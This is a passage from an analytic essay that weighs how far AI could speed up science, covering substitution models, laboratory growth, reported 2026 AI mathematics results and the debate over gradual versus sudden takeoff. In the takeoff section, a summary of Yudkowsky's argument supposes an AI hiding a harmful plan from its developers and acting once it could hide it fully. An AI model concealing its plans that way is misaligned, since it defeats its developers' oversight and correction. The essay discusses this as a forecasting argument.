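
### Is σ really that low?

The main objection to these models is that their values of σ come from small changes in prices. Economists have watched firms respond when wages rose or machines became cheaper, but nobody has seen what laboratories do when expert thinking becomes a million times cheaper. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however extreme the change.

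σ also tends to rise with time, because people find substitutes for whatever is scarce. Amodei's test on cells in a dish would be one such substitute, and he writes that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments. It could also search old data for answers that nobody had looked for, and use simulations where they are good enough.

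Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding everyone else up. A company that removed the worst bottleneck in drug development would make a fortune. Coey also doubts that numbers fitted to the past 40 years or more will still hold given the AI of the past few years.

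Benjamin Jones has a good answer to the claim that economists have seen only small changes. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster. He makes the same point about AlphaFold and about telescopes, which are vastly more powerful than the human eye. But each of these inventions did a few tasks, so they show what happens when much of research stays the same. Amodei claims that AI will do nearly all of the thinking.

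Substitution could also get harder as it goes on. AI would presumably replace the easiest experiments first, such as those whose results it could predict from existing data. The rest would be ones nobody knows how to simulate, and for them σ might be close to zero. So σ may rise for a few years as laboratories adapt, then fall as they run out of experiments that AI can replace.

### With today's laboratories

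Suppose first that thinking becomes unlimited but the world's laboratories stay the same size. The table gives the lowest σ at which research could go 10 or 100 times faster, depending on the share of today's research spending that AI cannot replace or make cheaper. "Money moves" means laboratories can use the money they save on thinking to run more experiments.

| Share AI cannot replace | 10 times | 10 times, money moves | 100 times | 100 times, money moves |
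|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33 | Any | 0.5 | Any |
| 10% | 0.5 | Any | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| One third | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

If equipment, materials and buildings remain a third of the cost, a tenfold speed-up needs a σ between 0.52 and 0.68. That is above Benjamin Jones's median for research, but inside the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu quote for machines and workers. A hundredfold speed-up needs at least 0.76, near the top of that range and well above what Jones and Tonetti consider realistic. It would be easier in fields where experiments are a small part of the cost.

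The columns match Amodei's figures only if human science without AI would have stayed at its present size. If it had instead kept growing by 4 percent a year, fitting a century of science into a decade would take an average of about 126 times today's annual research, and fitting 50 years into a decade would take about 16 times. That would make the upper end of Amodei's main prediction about as hard to achieve as the hundredfold column.

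### If the laboratories multiply

AI could also help build more laboratories. Research and development is only about 3 percent of the economy, so governments and companies could triple its budget and still leave 91 percent for everything else. Jones's model assumes that three times the money initially buys three times the research. In practice, a sudden tripling would run into shortages of microscopes, animal facilities and trained staff.

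In the longer run, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots replace almost all skilled human labour and build more factories, power plants and robots. They estimate from current manufacturing rates that industrial output could double every few years or even months. They think still faster growth is possible in principle, because bacteria and other living things copy themselves in days or less. Robots are the main obstacle. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect growth to start gradually because people will have to help build the first good robots.

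Energy and materials would probably not run out soon. Humanity uses about 0.01 percent as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times as much energy as people use now.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain why such growth could speed up. If AI can replace workers everywhere, factories can make every important input, including more AI. Better technology adds to the effect. They estimate that growth accelerates if doubling the stock of machines and computers raises output by more than about 60 percent, even though new ideas get harder to find.

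Solar power suggests how fast capacity can grow when factories can mass-produce the equipment. Its total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, doubling about every three years for almost half a century. Laboratories are more complicated than solar panels and need permits, specialised instruments and skilled people, so doubling their capacity in three years would be fast by past standards, though an industrial explosion might double it sooner.

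The next table combines growing laboratories with unlimited thinking, assuming σ = 0.5, equal shares and no movement of money. Under these assumptions, research can reach at most twice the laboratories' capacity. The figures are upper limits because they assume that construction speeds up on the first day and experiments give instant results.

| Laboratory capacity doubles every | Years of progress in the first year | In ten years, if human science had stayed the same size | In ten years, if human science had grown 4% a year |
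|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 79 | 36 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 179 | 53 |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 2,950 | 121 |

(The first-year figures assume that human science had stayed the same size. They would be slightly lower if it had grown.)

Amodei's main prediction, 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade, does not need a high σ if laboratories multiply. At σ = 0.5, doubling laboratories every two or three years puts it within reach if those years are measured by the pace of a science that had stayed the same size. If they are measured by the pace of a science that had kept growing, doubling every two years just reaches 50 years, and reaching 100 takes doubling almost every year. If laboratories hardly grow, the prediction needs either a σ above about 0.5 to 0.7 or a field in which physical work is a small part of the cost, which is not true of much of biology.

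At σ = 0.5, a thousand years of progress in ten is possible only if capacity doubles about every year and progress is measured against a science of constant size. A higher σ would make it easier. If the baseline is instead a human science that kept growing, even doubling capacity every six months would produce only about 280 years of progress in the decade.

Building more laboratories would do almost nothing to help fit a century of science into the first year. Even if laboratories doubled every six months, they would average only about twice their present size during that year. Nearly all of the hundredfold speed-up would have to come from replacing experiments with thinking, which requires a σ of almost 0.8 if physical work is a third of the cost. Amodei's doubts about the first year would therefore apply even if every experiment were instant, because there would be too few laboratories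 to run them in. A decade would leave time to build more.

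## Has AI sped up science so far, and in which fields?

AI has done enough research since the start of 2025 for a first test of the argument about delay. If waiting for experiments is what holds science back, AI should have sped up mathematics enormously, because mathematicians do not have to grow or build anything. It should have sped up laboratory biology much less, with materials science somewhere in between. The test is rough, because much of the evidence comes from AI well short of what Amodei calls powerful AI.

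### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In 2025 AI was still making small improvements to known results. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. An expert might have needed a few months to make any one of the improvements.

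A year later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the famous unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had guessed in 1946 that for n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler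 proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation on 16 October, with no human input. The two companies had spent resources on the same discovery, a kind of duplication that the exponent λ accounts for.

That day OpenAI also released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof,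 so part of the progress is due to people.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

### How the work was done

The clearest example of many AIs working in parallel is the work on another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that formal verification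 took another 17 hours.

The project took less than five days. If every agent ran the whole time, together they did 880,000 hours of work, about as much as one agent would do running nonstop for a century. Some of those hours were surely wasted on duplicated or hopeless attempts, but the agents never had to wait for slow physical processes such as cell division.

Most of OpenAI's other results took far less. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.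 OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million, far less than the cost of one large Phase 3 trial.

Leech and colleagues also give reasons to discount the headline number. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems it had posed. Only 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in research mathematics.

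Some results in the release depended on others. One paper uses two new theorems from the same batch to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Four other papers cite a paper showing that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip on either side of the region where they might lie. In human mathematics, each of these links might have taken a year or more, as an author wrote up a theorem and others read it.

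The Riemann proof also came through a chain of steps, with a person guiding the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

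Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the 17 million lines of Lean code. Checking the code took about a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled it, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false one.

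Proof checking in mathematics and clinical trials in medicine both show whether a promising idea is right, but checking a proof takes a day and trials take several years. That gap probably explains more of the difference in how much AI has sped up the two fields than any difference in how fast AI can work on their problems.

### What is an old problem worth?

Disproving the unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years, did not add 80 years of progress. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which were open at the same time, and mathematicians worked on most of them only now and then. If each of OpenAI's 372 problems had been open for 30 years, adding up their ages would give more than 11,000 years of progress for one day in October.

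How much AI has sped up science depends on when human researchers would have solved the same problem without AI, and what they would have learned from solving it. Nobody knows either, and the available measures differ widely.

| Yardstick | Pace before | What AI did in 2026 | Years of progress implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast date of a Riemann proof | Expected in 2035 | Proof in November | 9 |
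| Millennium Prize problems | One solved in 26 years | Two and a half solved in under three months | 65 |
| Age of the Riemann hypothesis | Open since 1859 | Proof in November | 167 |
| Share of zeros proved to lie on the line | Up less than 2 points since 1989 | Up 25.6 points in one attempt | More than 470 |

The forecast is from the prediction site Metaculus, a week before the proof. Mowshowitz notes that in July it still pointed to the 2040s. The forecast understates the gain from AI because forecasters already expected AI to help. The Millennium problems are also a tiny sample, and people solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, within three years of the prize announcement.

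The last row shows how misleading a technical measure can be. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Brian Conrey had passed 40 percent in 1989, so at the pace mathematicians had made since then, the same gain would have taken centuries. Three months later the full proof raised the share to 100 percent and made the August result obsolete.

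Some problems matter mainly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve them. Days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers already know in practice what their simulations can and cannot do. He feared that an AI solution might "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. That could leave mathematics worse off, but only if mathematicians lost interest in methods just because they already had the answer.

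### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists can also do much of their work without a laboratory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with well-defined answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes were in the human solutions.

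At a day each, these calculations would have taken an expert up to ten working weeks, and the model did them for less than $150. But a physicist had already decided what to calculate. If calculation takes half of a theorist's working time, making it instant would only double that person's output. A correct calculation also does not show that the theory behind it describes nature. Testing that may require a telescope or a particle collider.

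### Materials and the disputed crystals

In materials science, computers can quickly predict whether a crystal would be stable, but somebody then has to make it, which is slow.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, an AI that proposes crystal structures and estimates their energy. They checked its candidates with slower physical simulations and found 2.2 million new structures, listing about 380,000 as the most stable. Google DeepMind called this "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". This may be the earliest claim that AI had already compressed centuries of science.

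In 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predicted compounds and found little evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The compounds may well be stable, as predicted, but stability alone doesn't make them useful for the better batteries people had wanted.

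The other dispute was about making the crystals. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixed powders, heated them and identified the products with X-rays. They reported that in 17 days it made 41 of the 58 supposedly new compounds it attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random. The prediction software had assumed an ordered arrangement, so it treated them as new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous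 laboratory could do, but accepted that people could analyse the samples better.

Even if all 41 compounds had been new, the robots would have been far behind the predictions. At 58 attempts every 17 days, a laboratory like the A-Lab would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 crystals once, and a hundred such laboratories would need about three years. Each crystal takes little time to try, so materials science lacks throughput, which more funding could buy. It also lacks a quick and reliable way to check the powders it makes, comparable to what Lean provides for mathematical proofs.

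### Laboratory biology

At least one randomized experiment has tested how much AI helps with laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Both groups then attempted the same series of tasks in a real laboratory.

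Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so the results are consistent with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit.

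The trial is also only indirect evidence about delay. The volunteers were learning skills that working biologists already have, so their mistakes, such as contaminating a dish, don't show how long experts spend waiting for cultures to grow. The trial is better evidence that written advice from an AI can't replace hands-on practice. The drug rentosertib, still in Phase 3 after a fast start, is better evidence about delay.

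### Are scientists getting more done?

Studies of whole fields mostly count papers. The study of 41 million papers that Djajadikerta cites is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues. Besides the narrowing of topics, it found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. Much of that gap may have existed without AI, since productive scientists with large teams are probably quicker to adopt new tools.

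Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* by following the same researchers over time. They looked for signs of AI writing in 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. After researchers began to use AI for drafting, their output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. Complex prose had once been associated with better papers, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with worse ones. AI users also cited newer and less famous work, which counts against the fear that AI leads everyone to the same few papers.

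An 89 percent rise in papers is far less than a tenfold rise in progress. Estimates of AI's effect on discoveries are harder to find. In the best-known one, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, reported in 2024 that AI had helped 1,018 scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, which makes the estimate unusable. For most laboratory sciences, nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much AI has sped up discovery, so it would be as hard to defend a claim of no effect as a claim of a large one.

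### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the extra papers may be part of the problem. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), they start from a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, the scientists rated those of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s, even though the number of researchers had grown enormously.

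Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is one cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so as the number rises, they focus on those that are already famous and miss unusual ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding people for how much they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

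They also worry that scientists already make serious mistakes with AI. Before chatbots existed, errors in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Their other worry is that AI might prop up bad theories by making them predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions accurately by adding small circles to their orbits, and an AI that improved those predictions would have given them less reason to put the Sun at the centre instead.

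The evidence for a slowdown is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Bloom and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ideas getting harder to find. If so, science needs more research effort, and AI would help. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this can explain only part of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening fields with easy problems. Both claims could be true. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the measures are flawed. For example, a popular test of whether a paper "disrupts" its field does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

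The shortage is of human attention. An AI can read every paper in a field, including those with no citations, and could tell a biologist which three matter. It is unclear whether it would choose well, and if it ranked papers by fame it would make matters worse. In mathematics, a proof checker catches errors however many papers there are. Most sciences have nothing like it, so the warning about errors matters much more there. A false result in biology can waste years of other people's experiments before anyone notices.

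### Solving without understanding

Mathematicians have made a related complaint about results that are certainly correct. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they called solving problems a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

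Tao (2026), for example, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as Lean code. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Even a readable paper may not help. Torres also reports that Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the Lean proof released with it, so anyone studying the paper is reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

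However, people have understood some of the other results quickly. Researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in days. OpenAI released the theorem about the zeta function's empty strip on 6 October, and human experts had worked through it by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the implications "staggering". Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof greatly too.

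A proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. Claude and Alpöge needed only six weeks to get from OpenAI's October result to the full hypothesis, even though other mathematicians were slow to absorb that result. The medallists are right that a proof no one understands lacks much of what mathematicians value. That matters less for Amodei's forecast, because patients can benefit from a drug that no one fully understands, and many already do.

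### How well the pattern fits

AI's effects on different fields so far follow the order the delay argument predicts. AI has transformed mathematics, can do many of a theoretical physicist's calculations, and has predicted more crystals than anyone can test, but it has not yet had a large measured effect on laboratory biology.

Another explanation is that AI does best where developers can train it on checkable answers, which would predict almost the same order of fields. Subjects such as philosophy can help separate the two explanations, because they need no laboratory but also lack checkable answers. AI has produced nothing in those subjects comparable to its mathematical results of 2026. This suggests that an absence of experiments is not enough for AI to do well, and that some of biology's lag could shrink as AI gets better at work that is hard to check, though studies of ageing in mice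 would still have to wait for the mice to grow old.

The difference in dates also exaggerates the contrast between the laboratory and mathematics results. Hong's volunteers used mid-2025 AI, from a time when AlphaEvolve was making small improvements on 23 of 67 problems. A fair comparison with the mathematics of late 2026 would need a laboratory trial using models from the same period.

Amodei doubted that a century of progress in biology could fit into one year, but his reasons hardly apply to mathematics, where the delay before the first results is close to zero. In the earlier illustration, a century's 20 dependent rounds would fit into a year if each took 18 days. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project took less than five days, and the chain of steps from OpenAI's October result to the Riemann proof took 41 days.

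The results in mathematics therefore make it believable that AI could answer a century's worth of existing questions in a year when the work doesn't require growing or building anything. Measured by Millennium problems solved, progress in the autumn of 2026 was even faster. The pace might not last, because AI is working through a backlog built up over generations and may be solving the easier problems first, although OpenAI's model still had no result on about nine tenths of its 4,000 problems.

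A century of mathematics would also contain questions that nobody has asked yet. A list of open problems from 1926 could not have included the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because mathematicians had not yet worked out what an algorithm was.

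## Would the change come gradually or suddenly?

Amodei's doubts about the first year can be read, perhaps mistakenly, as a reason to expect AI itself to arrive gradually. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, quoted the passage about 1,000 years and 100 years in his notes on the essay and wrote that he agreed completely. He said he had been telling people that they would see "singularity-like" advances coming long before they happened, and that "AGI won't go from 0 to 100 overnight".

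In the passage Lockwood agreed with, Amodei was writing about how fast biology could advance once powerful AI existed. He set aside how and when that AI would come to exist, so the passage does not support Lockwood's view of AGI, though that view may be right.

### What could be gradual

"Gradual" can describe the change in AI's abilities, in the pace of science, or in people's lives. Suppose a company's AI went in one week from the level of an average scientist to far beyond any human. Cells would grow no faster and trials would still take years, so biology would speed up gradually, and most patients would notice nothing for a long time. Slow experiments are therefore compatible with a sudden gain in AI ability.

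Gradual progress in a technology could also lead to a sudden change in its use. Self-driving cars might improve a little every year and then fill a city's streets within months of a change in the law.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three beliefs that people often hold together: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce AI far more capable than any person, and that such AI will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The argument about delay applies only to the third.

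Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. In a gradual takeoff (also called "slow" or "soft"), each stage follows from a slightly weaker one that already had large effects. In a sudden takeoff ("fast" or "hard"), AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones with little in between. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 debate, describes a gradual takeoff as one where the world "already looks pretty crazy" by the time human-level AI arrives, after several years of wild economic growth, and a sudden takeoff as one where everything changes when human-level AI arrives.

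### Weaker versions come first

The best-known argument for a gradual takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, so the world would already have changed enormously by the time the incredibly intelligent one arrived.

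Christiano turned this into a testable prediction, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, close to its usual rate, the world economy takes 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had. Growth of 20 percent a year, the top of the range Amodei has suggested, would be just enough to double world output in four years if the whole world grew that fast.

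One reason to expect weaker versions to have large effects is that they would be profitable to build. If it is worth spending a billion dollars to build an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half a billion six months earlier on a weaker one that could transform several industries. Whoever built the weaker one would have had six months of huge profits. Christiano thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

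Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against Christiano in the 2021 debate. He accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first, but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. He points out that no currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argues that an AI able to hide 95 percent of a harmful plan from its developers would have good reason to do nothing, since they would probably catch it. An AI that could hide the whole plan might act, so a slight improvement in its ability to hide could completely change its behaviour.

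Yudkowsky also objected that rules and delays limit what a somewhat cleverer designer can achieve in housing, medicine and much else. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day or two, for example, so an AI that does it in an hour adds little while trials and approvals take years. He therefore expected world output to stay near its trend until some AI became powerful enough to get around human institutions altogether. If he is right, the delays that make Amodei doubt a century of progress in the first year would also hide the approach of far more powerful AI and make its arrival more of a shock.

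Christiano replied that AI could help expand factories, solar power, robotics and computer manufacturing, and that some countries would surely allow it. This seems right for a decade-long takeoff, but a two-year takeoff might not leave enough time to build the factories.

### The case for a sudden change

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a sudden change. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

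His argument does not determine how fast the explosion would be. If each machine took ten years to design the next, most people who saw the explosion begin would die before it ended. Yudkowsky tried to explain why it might be fast and why little might happen before it.

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Suppose a reactor starts with a million neutrons. If each one leads to an average of 0.999 new neutrons, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. If each one leads to an average of 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A very small improvement in the reactor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that the gap between the two might be only days.

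A process that crosses such a threshold can still be slow. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team plenty of time to watch the instruments and shut the reactor down. The speed depends on how long each round takes. For AI, a round means designing, training and testing a new model, which has so far taken months.

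Yudkowsky's main historical example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our genes and have brains about a third the size of ours, but they have made no progress toward space travel. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can produce a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

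Christiano thinks the comparison is weak because evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, and a chimpanzee slightly better at science would not have left more. AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they would notice and sell an AI that was even a little better at science. Yudkowsky answers that a small evolutionary change had enormous consequences, whatever evolution was selecting for, so such changes must exist.

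He is right about that, but the example is weaker evidence that the consequences come quickly. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people did not farm or write. Much of what separates us from chimpanzees is knowledge people built up over thousands of generations. Language models learn from that knowledge before they can reason as well as people do. This makes them useful for many jobs at a stage when a chimpanzee would be useful for almost none, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

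A change can also be gradual for the people who make it and sudden for everyone else. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. Several mathematical results in 2026 partly support this, because they came from internal models that the public could not use. But no company seems to have been far ahead of its rivals, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. Christiano would expect this when several rich companies are working on the same technology.

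### How often do technologies jump?

If sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology, that is a reason to doubt that AI will make one. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out how rare they are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

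AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. For example, suppose the best machine five years ago reached 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to count the jump as a real departure from it.

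They found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also clear. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, and the table shows six of these events.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
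| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that a given trend had a large, clear jump about once every thousand years, which implies about a 1 percent chance in any particular decade. But that average includes many ancient years in which almost nothing happened. The paper also found that about 14 percent of all the progress in its 38 trends came in such jumps. The 14 percent figure is the better guide for a technology that may go through decades of progress in a few years. It is probably too high for technology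 in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. Planes flew a little faster and farther almost every year after 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Anyone following planes as well as ships could have seen it coming. AI could produce the same kind of surprise. An AI that makes a serious mistake once a day can't run a three-week laboratory project alone, however clever it is, but one that makes such a mistake once a year can.

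Some jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years.

Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average. Trends closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, had only 0.3 each, none of them large. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother on the things people are really trying to improve. But only six trends were of the second kind, so the difference could be partly luck.

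The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years' progress. But 15 of the 38 trends suddenly changed speed at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change came with a jump. If AI progress does jump, faster progress may well follow.

### One task after another

Another reason to expect a gradual change is that jobs consist of many tasks, and AI will probably learn some of them years before others. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the thinking work in the economy (weighted by its value in 2020) to AI that could do all of it.

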